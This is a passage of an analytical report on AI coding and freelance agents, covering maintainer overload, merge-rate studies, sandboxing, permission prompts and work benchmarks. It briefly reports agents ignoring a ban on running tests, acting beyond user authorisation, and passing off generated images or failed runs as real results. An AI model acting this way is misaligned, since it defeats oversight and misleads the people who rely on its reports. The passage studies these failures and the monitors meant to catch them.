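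Two-thirds of the requests linked to an existing issue, so most started from a problem that somebody had already written down. Maintainers often gave no reason for rejecting a request. When they did, they more often said that the change made no sense to them (122 requests) or had no value they could see (92) than that the fix was incorrect (64) or the build failed (42). Another 76 duplicated a request that was already open. Automated tests can catch a failed build before anyone reads the code, but someone who knows the project has to decide whether a change is worth having.

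Maintainers may also have rejected some good work. For 117 pull requests, the only recorded reason was that the code looked AI-generated. Submitters protested in just 4.1% of all cases, which Raskin and colleagues treat as partial reassurance that the maintainers judged well. But someone who spent two minutes on a request has little reason to argue over its rejection.

### Accurate reports that still overwhelm curl

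The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, began paying strangers for reports of security flaws in April 2019 through a platform called HackerOne. Daniel Stenberg, curl's leader, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January 2026. AI-generated reports had multiplied by then, and each took hours to check. He also moved reporting to GitHub, but soon called that a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026) and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

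By April, Stenberg said that the slop had stopped and that curl was getting more and more good reports, almost all made with AI. Ending the payments may have driven away careless reporters, but AI models were also improving, and it is unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed.

The better reports did not reduce the work. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg calls AI-assisted reports "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy, and explains that the project cannot ignore real flaws just because AI helped find them. In *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026, he writes that about ten new reports arrived each day that same week. He spent most of the week sorting, fixing and dismissing them, and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

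Stenberg's next step was to let more people help. Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can assess them or help write the advisory. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) reports that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The policy raises H, the hours available for review, but it lets attackers see minor flaws before a fix is ready. Stenberg describes it as a survival measure and expects no relief for several months.

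Even invited AI work can arrive faster than maintainers can review it. In late October, curl signed up for Anthropic's free AI scan for security flaws in important open-source projects. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the first email listed 45 vulnerabilities, with programs to reproduce them and, in many cases, suggested patches. The maintainers still had to work out which ones put users at risk. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, and most of the others were real bugs with no security consequence.

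Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. If each takes a maintainer two to eight hours, as he suggested, a hundred reports would need 200 to 800 hours.

### Caps and closed doors

GitHub gave projects new ways to limit pull requests in 2026. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, which GitHub published in February, describes settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests each person without write access can have open. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts do not count. Curl has since lowered its cap to two, whether or not a contributor uses AI. All of these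 controls sort requests by who sent them, so they save maintainers time reading code but also turn away some people with good work to offer.

The company behind tldraw, a drawing tool, decided in January to close all outside pull requests automatically. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, explains in *Stay away from my trash!* (2026) that the worst of them began with his own AI. He had a command that turned a hurried note about a bug into a well-organised issue. When the note was too vague, the AI sometimes invented a bug or proposed a useless solution, and Ruiz would close or rewrite the issue. Strangers' agents took these issues at face value and wrote code for them. In the past nobody would have put much work into such poor issues, but now they looked professional and the code took almost no effort to write. Nobody had first checked whether the issues made sense, which only an insider could do well.

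Ruiz goes further and doubts that outside code is worth having. He argues that if writing code is now the easy part, his team, which knows the project better than outsiders do, can have its own agents write it. He still wants strangers' bug reports and opinions.

Ladybird, a web browser under development, stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June and closed the ones already open. Kling (2026), in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, gives security as one of the main reasons. A browser runs untrusted material from the whole internet, so an attacker needs only one well-disguised flaw. A substantial patch used to be reasonable evidence that its author meant well, because it took so much effort, but agents have made that evidence easy to fake. Ladybird's maintainers use AI tools every day, and they still welcome bug reports and website testing from anyone.

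The game engine Godot still accepts pull requests from outsiders but restricts what newcomers may submit. Under the policy announced in Godot (2026), anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of code. The policy bans autonomous agents and lets people use AI only for minor help such as code completion. Godot says that review is its largest bottleneck, and that reviewers used to accept tedious work because it trained future maintainers. Reviewing the work of an agent that a stranger runs for one task does not train a future maintainer. A project that loses this training may have fewer reviewers in a few years, and so may one that closes pull requests altogether.

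### Why merge rates in AIDev do not measure acceptance by strangers

The best-known large dataset of pull requests opened by coding agents on GitHub is AIDev. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 requests, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Merge rates in this subset are often high, but in many cases the person who accepted the work had asked the agent for it.

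Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same user submitted and merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones. This happens because some agents, including OpenAI's Codex, submit work under the account of whoever launched them, and that person can merge the request if they have write access. Codex accounts for 65% of the subset.

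Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, calculates that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only 39.7% of all agent pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Some developers may have read the code carefully before opening the request, but the records don't show whether they did.

Newer data also come mostly from insiders. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code around June 2026. Submitters merged 95% of them personally, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Even submitters with no public connection to a project usually merged their own work, and those who did must have had write access.

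Hua also used a natural experiment, in which a US export order cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for 19 days in June and its users switched to weaker models. Their merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that chance could easily explain. More than 90% of their pull requests merged before the model came out, which left little room for improvement. Because the merge rate barely changed with a better model, it is a poor guide to how a sceptical maintainer would judge the work.

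A more useful measure is whether someone other than the author approved the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all by one called Devin, with 953 by humans in the same five projects in the first half of 2025.

| | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Review or comment by a third party | 89% | 95% |
| Approval by a third party | 35% | 53% |
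| Share merged, with approval | 95% | 96% |
| Share merged, without approval | 12% | 61% |
| Share merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Once a third party had approved a pull request, it was almost equally likely to be merged whether an agent or a person had written it. Much of the overall gap in merge rates came from people merging their own unapproved work, which Devin's separate bot account normally did not do. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the merge rate was 39% for agents and 35% for people.

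The difference in approval also depends heavily on one project, crewAI, where third parties approved 31 of 283 agent requests and 205 of 284 human ones. In the other four projects combined, the published figures imply approval rates of about 44% for agents and 45% for people. One pair of crewAI requests suggests that the author's identity can matter more than the code. Devin proposed deleting two lines of duplicate text and closed the request after eight days without an approval. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion, received an approval within seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that. However, crewAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a separate comparison of 358 performance fixes from many projects also found a lower approval rate for agents (24%) than for people (41%).

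Even this comparison does not separate outsiders' pull requests from insiders'. Devin uses a bot account no matter who launches it, and in one of the study's examples the request came from someone at the company that owned the project. The figures mostly show how teams treat an agent's work when a second person reviews it.

Approval is also weak evidence that the code matches its description. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 performance fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen improved performance by the researchers' standard, three fell short of the claimed gain, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in ways not mentioned in their descriptions. One altered a permission check so that some rules no longer worked as before. The researchers picked fixes that came with tests and were feasible to run, so these proportions may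 not hold for agent work in general.

Differences between task types may be more informative than the overall merge rate. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 7,156 closed AIDev pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

| Type of task | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
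| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

This filter removes pull requests that nobody but the author looked at, but a single comment is enough to pass it, and the author could still merge the request. Reviewers may also be more lenient with documentation. Performance work had a low merge rate in the .NET project as well, though tests had a much higher one there. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that agents can get some kinds of work accepted more easily than others, but it is little help in estimating how often a stranger's agent would succeed.

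### Better patches at SwiftTerm

Miguel de Icaza does not regret the arrival of AI contributions to SwiftTerm, the seven-year-old library for building terminal windows that he maintains. He estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (November 2026), he describes early AI patches as superficial and often wrong, but says that over the past year they have become mostly right in approach, even if they need more work. He also says that people who would once have sent a complaint now send a detailed fix.

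De Icaza values these requests because each one shows that a real user ran into a problem. Before reading a patch closely, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and they regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He then tells the contributor what to fix, or finishes the work himself if the contributor disappears. He pays for these reviews, and concedes that his approach would be hard to scale in projects where a few maintainers are already overstretched.

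De Icaza also has experience as a contributor. His team has made some 60 to 80 improvements to its own copy of Godot, and he offered the project one small fix that the team had already used. He disclosed how he had used AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its rules. He argues that such rules punish honesty and keep good fixes in private copies. Godot could reply that its reviewers can't easily tell his patch from the hundreds that nobody has tested.

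De Icaza and Lamb disagree less than their accounts suggest. SwiftTerm's contributors are mostly people who needed the fix, and Lamb reviews DataFusion users' pull requests first because they need the fixes too. A user knows that the problem exists and can tell whether the change solved it, which makes up for part of what an outsider's agent lacks. DataFusion's trouble comes largely from contributors who know neither of these things, and SwiftTerm seems to get few of them.

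### Projects that run their own agents instead

Several projects that limit or refuse outside code now use their own agents for much of the same work. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, describes how Vercel did this for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. It says that four weeks later these agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70–80% of issues. The team comes to trust a particular agent and prompt after seeing them fix one category of bug many times, according to Vercel engineer Lars Grammel, but it has no such record for a stranger's agent.

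The Flue project, which develops a framework for building agents, converts every outside pull request into an issue or a discussion. Its maintainers decide what is worth doing, then have their own agents do it. They still get evidence of a real problem, which is what de Icaza values in a stranger's patch, without having to review the stranger's code.

Maintainers can save a lot of time by choosing tasks before an agent works on them. Toub spent less than three minutes per issue when he used his phone to pick tasks for the .NET agent. If each review takes 30 minutes, the low end of his estimate, and maintainers merge two-thirds of the pull requests they asked for, choosing and reviewing take about 50 minutes of insider time per merged change. Unsolicited pull requests need no time for choosing, but maintainers would have to merge about 61% of them to spend as little time per merged change.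 At a merge rate of 20%, each merged change would take 150 minutes. Maintainers can reject obvious junk in much less than 30 minutes, which narrows the gap, but plausible code for a pointless task takes longer to recognise.

The flood of unsolicited pull requests is therefore strong evidence that review capacity limits how much outside work a project can use, and curl's experience suggests the limit remains even when most of the work is accurate. But it is weak evidence against giving agents only an outsider's permissions. A maintainer can also assign tasks to an agent that can't merge anything, and can decide how many to start and stop when the reviewers fall behind.

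## Coding agents in a sealed workspace

Pull request records from real projects reflect many influences, including who chose the task, who reviewed the result and which model wrote the code. An experiment can hold these fixed and remove one permission at a time, and researchers have done this with a coding agent's permission to run code.

### Fixing bugs without running tests

An agent fixing a bug usually reads the code, edits it, runs tests and revises the edit if a test fails. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.8 test runs per bug across 7,745 public logs of agents at work. To run tests, an agent needs a sandbox with the right version of the programming language and every component the project depends on. Somebody has to build and maintain that sandbox for each project, which would be unnecessary if agents did just as well by reading the code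 alone.

The researchers took 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects on GitHub. Each task gives the agent a bug report and a copy of the code from before the fix. When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs its own tests to check whether the bug is gone. Half the bugs came from a subset called Lite. The other half came from a subset called Verified, whose tests people had checked to make sure they accepted valid fixes.

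Three agents attempted each bug at five levels of permission, for 3,000 attempts in total. They were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Newer models have since superseded all three. At the strictest level, the prompt prohibited running tests or project scripts, and the sandbox lacked the components the project needed to run, but the agent could still read and search all the code. The table shows the share of bugs each agent fixed.

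| Agent and subset | No test runs | Budget of one run | Budget of three | Told to weigh the cost | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

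The three middle columns are hard to interpret because the budgets were only instructions. With a budget of one run, Claude Code tried to run tests about six times per bug.

Taking away test runs lowered the success rate of the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But each comparison covers only 100 bugs, too few to rule out a modest loss. Across the 400 pairs of attempts, the agent fixed the bug only with unlimited test runs in 21 pairs and only without any in 16. If the pairs are independent, these results are compatible with anything from a gain of about two points without test runs to a loss of about four.

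Claude Code also sometimes ignored the ban, although missing components limited it to fewer than one usable test result for every two bugs. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified half with the test commands blocked. Claude Code fixed 63% of the bugs, four percentage points fewer than with no limit, so its true loss may be somewhat larger than the average for both agents suggests.

Without test runs, Claude Code finished in about half the time and used 56–62% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Codex used at most 14% fewer tokens and took at most 8% less time. Skipping tests therefore does not reliably make an agent much cheaper, but it always saves the work of maintaining a test environment.

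Test runs made so little difference partly because the agents could usually find the fault by reading. On bugs they fixed both with and without tests, Claude Code and Codex edited at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time in either setting. In 54–66% of cases, the agent also made only one edit and never changed it.

The agents' own tests were also poor at catching bad fixes. Among the bugs that Claude Code failed to fix in both settings, tests it ran itself had passed at least once in 81% of cases, compared with 100% for Codex. An agent that misunderstands a bug will probably choose tests based on the same misunderstanding. The outsider agent in the payments example similarly passed every test it had after fixing the fault for only one bank.

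Less controlled evidence supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of Verified tasks while writing test files in only 2.4% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 2.6 percentage points more in the same simple agent program. In the logs that Lin and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 ran tests about five times as often as GPT-5.2 in that program. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the value of testing.

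The main weakness of all this evidence is that SWE-bench Verified fixes are small, averaging about 17 changed lines in one sample of 95. On the 13 Verified bugs whose fixes touched four or more separate places, Claude Code fixed six without tests and three with them, so the harder bugs in this set showed no sign of needing tests more. But 13 is a tiny sample, and Lin and colleagues note that other work, such as making a program faster or finding security flaws, may depend on running the code.

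The models may also have seen the published fixes in training. An agent that remembers a fix has little need to test it, which would make the loss look smaller than it is. Lin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the patches from the two settings. Only 24% of Claude Code's pairs and 1% of Codex's were identical, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely as the main explanation. A model could still remember roughly where the fault was. OpenCode's model was trained before Verified came out and also showed no average loss. This is only weak evidence against recall, because the original fixes were public long before the benchmark and the agent fixed too few bugs to show a loss clearly.

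Limiting an agent's tools also seems to matter little, as long as it can still run code. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex either their usual tools, mainly a command line, or a single tool for running code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points on 100 SWE-bench bugs and on a set of computing tasks. Using the single tool cost between 25% less and 14% more than the cheapest alternative, depending on the agent and the task. An organisation that finds one tool easier to monitor could therefore probably insist on it without losing much useful work.

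### Why the .NET agent seemed to need a working build

These results seem to conflict with Toub's record of the .NET project, where the merge rate rose by about 30 points after the team enabled the agent to build and test the code.

One likely reason is that .NET is hard to build. Python runs source code directly, so a careful reader can often tell whether a small fix will work. Most of .NET has to be compiled first, and a single mistyped name can make that fail. The project also mixes several programming languages, and a change that works on Linux may fail on Windows or a phone. An agent that cannot compile anything can therefore make many more kinds of mistakes in .NET than in a small Python fix.

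The agents also knew different things about their situation. Lin and colleagues told their agents that the project's components were missing, so most attempts went straight to reading and editing. Nobody had told the .NET agent about the firewall, and it spent much of its effort on builds that could not succeed. Some of the later improvement may have come from no longer wasting that effort.

The acceptance checks differed too. SWE-bench runs its tests on every patch, so a fix the agent never tested still counts as a success if it works. A .NET maintainer who receives code that its author has never compiled may reasonably stop reviewing it.

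The .NET team made several changes at once, so being able to run code may explain only part of the rise. The two results are therefore compatible. Without test runs, agents score at most a few points lower on small Python bugs. The drop is probably larger on large compiled projects, but the .NET figures don't isolate its size.

For most organisations, deciding whether to let an agent run code in a sandbox is easier than measuring how much useful work it can do there. Running code in a sandbox gives an agent no power over shared systems, so organisations can allow an outsider to do it with little risk. The drawback is the work of keeping the sandbox up to date.

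### Network access and answers that are already online

A coding agent uses the internet to download packages, read documentation and look up solutions to similar problems. Insiders can supply much of this in advance. Microsoft's MAUI team, for example, recommends downloading packages and completing a first build before the firewall restrictions begin. But the team can supply only what it predicts the agent will need. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package, somebody has to add it or approve its source.

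The value of the remaining access is hard to measure, because most test tasks come from public projects and their answers are online. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 292 tasks in which agents maintain user documentation for open-source software. In an earlier version, 31% of runs retrieved the original pull request, even though the researchers had disguised the project. Another 6% copied from earlier agents' work on the same machine. Comparing connected and disconnected agents on public tasks like these would exaggerate how much the connection helps with a company's new internal problem, which has no published answer to find.

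Remembered answers cause the opposite error, making the restriction look less harmful than it would be on new work. A disconnected agent whose training data included the solution loses little without the internet. Yang and colleagues deleted each project's history before the agent started so that it could not find the later fix there, but they could not remove the fix from a model's training data. Fair comparisons would need private tasks or ones written after the models were trained.

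The current DoGBench blocks all network access except to the company that provides the model. Liu and colleagues say that internet access can be valuable in ordinary documentation work, but they do not measure how much it helps. Without it, the best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100, where 100 means meeting every requirement. On another measure, the best agent delivered an update with no critical defect in 39% of the tasks that needed an update.

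Most of that shortfall probably has little to do with the network. Liu and colleagues left out tasks that needed information from outside the public project and the request, so the agents should have had what they needed. In 33% of the 1,267 patches they audited, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30%, it had updated the first suitable page and left other affected pages out of date. However, leaving out tasks that needed outside information also removes the work on which an outsider would be at the greatest disadvantage.

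Some of the tasks needed no documentation update. GPT-5.5 wrote an unnecessary patch for 25 of 35 such tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 for five. Unnecessary patches take up reviewers' time, so an agent that avoids them can be worth more to a busy team than one that writes slightly better updates.

### Approving each step or working freely inside a boundary

An organisation can limit an agent by having a person approve each step, or by fixing a boundary and letting the agent work freely inside it. Anthropic has tried both with Claude Code, which by default asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. The great majority of interruptions therefore change nothing, though the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness,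 since most of the requests are probably harmless.

The alternative is a sandbox on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the agent can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers, and that the user is notified of any attempt to exceed these limits. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

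A sandbox lets an insider start several agents and return when they finish, whereas step-by-step approval requires the insider to stay nearby while the agent works, which adds to h in the cost formula. The time needed to review the result, r, stays much the same, because the sandbox limits the damage an agent can do while it works but doesn't make its code correct.

Anthropic calls a sandbox "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Maintenance effort grows with the variety of work the agents do, though perhaps barely with their number. A team whose agents only fix Python bugs needs one setup, but it needs several if it also wants database changes and phone apps.

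Stronger isolation can cause further problems. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the connectors to other software on the computer, partly because some need to reach local programs such as databases. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets them export activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

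Anthropic offers automated approval for work that a sandbox would block. A separate AI model checks each risky action before it happens. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user authorised. The second sample is small, but a miss rate close to that is too high for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic says the feature should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. It is better suited to people who would otherwise let the agent run with no checks.

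### Passing the tests and getting merged

Maintainers may still refuse a patch that passes SWE-bench's tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined how often this happens. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 bugs. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written them.

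Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that rate as its baseline, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. On this adjusted scale, maintainers would still not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, each model's merge rate was about a third to a half of its test score.

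Some rejected patches did not properly fix the bug, and others broke code elsewhere. Many worked but were wordy or did not meet the project's standards. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

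The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Claude Code also used in the test-run experiment. If maintainers would merge a third to a half of its passing patches there too, they would accept about 21 to 32 of its 64 Lite bug fixes made with unlimited test runs as submitted. Without test runs, it fixed one fewer bug on that subset. The comparison is rough because the projects and agent programs differed, and neither study measured whether running tests makes a patch more acceptable to a maintainer. Still, far more work seems to be lost because maintainers wouldn't merge passing patches than because the agent can't run tests.

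The difference may be larger for bigger changes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The original human changes averaged more than 500 lines. METR's own staff did the reviewing and the model is now old, so the result is weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

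Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. METR found this problem in only 1 of the 27 bugs for which it checked failed patches, though people had already screened the tests in Verified. An organisation that uses its own old tests to decide which patches to accept should expect to reject some valid fixes and accept some bad ones.

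Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark meant to capture the maintainers' full standard. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and defined what would make a patch fit to merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers correct behaviour, damage to other features, style and the project's conventions. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

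That is far too long to spend on an ordinary bug, even though much of the time presumably went into building and checking the benchmark. For a single fix, reviewing the patch usually takes less work than specifying in advance everything that could be wrong with it.

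## Freelance projects and the company knowledge a brief leaves out

Clients often hire strangers and give them no more than a page of instructions and a folder of files. A freelancer hired through a website such as Upwork reads the brief, does the work on their own computer and sends back a result, which the client can reject. This form of outsider access covers many kinds of work besides software. It also allows a fair test of agents, because a person has already done each job under much the same limits.

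### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, music, games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

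Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an agent the brief, the client's files and a list of file formats that the judges can open. The agent works alone and delivers one result. Three people independently compare that result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The benchmark's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

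The researchers considered giving judges a detailed checklist for each project. But in early trials, work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to an overall judgement. Even with the brief and a finished example, they could not write down everything that made the work acceptable.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025, and Import AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the judges had scored the rest. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that the rate would still have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now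 gives 15.8%, or 38 projects, up from six at launch. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

Fable 5 also leads Scale Labs' public ranking, but the ranking has no scores for the stronger models released in the autumn. Some of those models appear in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test with 122 public tasks from professional work, where the leading agents pass between 41% and 46%. Those scores are not comparable with the ranking's, because the test's tasks have verifiable outcomes and leave out much of freelance clients' judgement of quality.

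Better models account for only part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when the work needed one. Each agent also revised its drafts after a second agent reviewed them as a demanding client would. The model clearly mattered too, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same improvements as Fable 5 but scored about half as much or less. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens are more expensive.

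In June, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI did not expect agents to improve quickly, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). The top score was then 4.17%, and in the July results it was almost four times as high. Estimates of what agents can do from a brief may go out of date just as fast.

### Which projects the agents completed

The first successes came mostly in a few kinds of work. Scale Labs lists sound effects, separating a singer's voice from a recording, logos, advertising images, written reports and data retrieval. Many of these jobs produce a single file. Agents did worse when a project had many parts that had to match. In some architectural projects, for example, the design of a house changed from one view to the next.

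Judges gave more than one reason for some of the early failures. They found the work to be of poor quality in 45.6% of cases and incomplete in 35.7%. They found technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files, in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%.

The newer models' work looks much better, but often still isn't good enough to sell. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with the centre stone changed to a different cut, and realistic images of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client supplied a voice recording and wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The new models' animations were smoother and matched the sound better. A third sent a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted an accurate floor plan, furniture layouts and images of a redesigned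 bathroom. Fable 5 again did best of the three models, but the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted its work on any of these projects.

The length of a project was a poor guide to whether an agent could do it. Success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional needed increased. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they still fail at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a recorded song or trying out a fast-moving game. A client would therefore gain little by giving agents only the short jobs.

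Clients need to choose which projects to give an agent, because trying it on everything may not save money. A client who gave every project to Fable 5 first and hired a freelancer whenever it failed would save about $100 per project (15.8% of $633), assuming its successes were spread evenly across cheap and expensive projects. But computing could cost up to $150 per project, and someone would still have to check the result.

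That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate matched the human rate for four older models, then tried it on two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
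| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

These rates imply that people would have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the AI judge accepted, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 work. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show its actual 3D model, much as the .NET MAUI team's agent had drawn a phone and submitted it as a screenshot. A reviewer can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program and looking at its shape. AI judges are poor at this because, like the agents that do the work, they struggle to operate professional software. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for choosing an agent, but it cannot replace the client's own check.

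Lack of access explains few of these failures. The freelancers had worked from essentially the same briefs and files, and the researchers asked them for anything that seemed to be missing. Seeing the jeweller's internal records would not have helped Fable 5 shape the prongs. The freelancers did have some advantages, since they could use programs such as Photoshop that do not run on the agents' Linux machines, and some may have exchanged messages with the client. But an agent with an employee's access to the client's systems would probably have failed most of the same projects. In the cost formula, p, the chance of acceptance, is low with either kind of access, so Fable 5's 84% failure rate should not be attributed to outsider access.

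### Projects that were easy to hand over

The benchmark contains only work that somebody could hand over in a brief. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and removed those unsuited to a standard test, such as work that needs physical labour or takes months to show results. They also rejected individual projects that required talking to people. The final set covers 23 categories.

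In their article for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham object that the remaining tasks are unusually self-contained, since the agent gets everything it needs and almost nothing else. It has no clients to question, no half-finished files from other projects to ignore, and no company policy or strategy to consider. The researchers also removed private and personal information, which may have made the data simpler. Brand and Burnham accept that this is fairly realistic for freelancing, where projects need little background, but not for an office job. They expect that even if agents scored very high, employees would keep their jobs but delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

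Given this objection, the 15.8% estimates only how often an agent succeeds once somebody has written an adequate brief. Neither that figure nor merge rates measure how much of a company's work anyone could brief adequately.

Epoch AI has since tested agents on its own work, which is less tidy. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context for themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in a later round, also fell short of the standard for employees, according to *How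 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

More background would not obviously have fixed the mistakes Hong and colleagues describe. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Agents did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues had already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch had begun to automate it.

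### A company whose records point to the wrong answer

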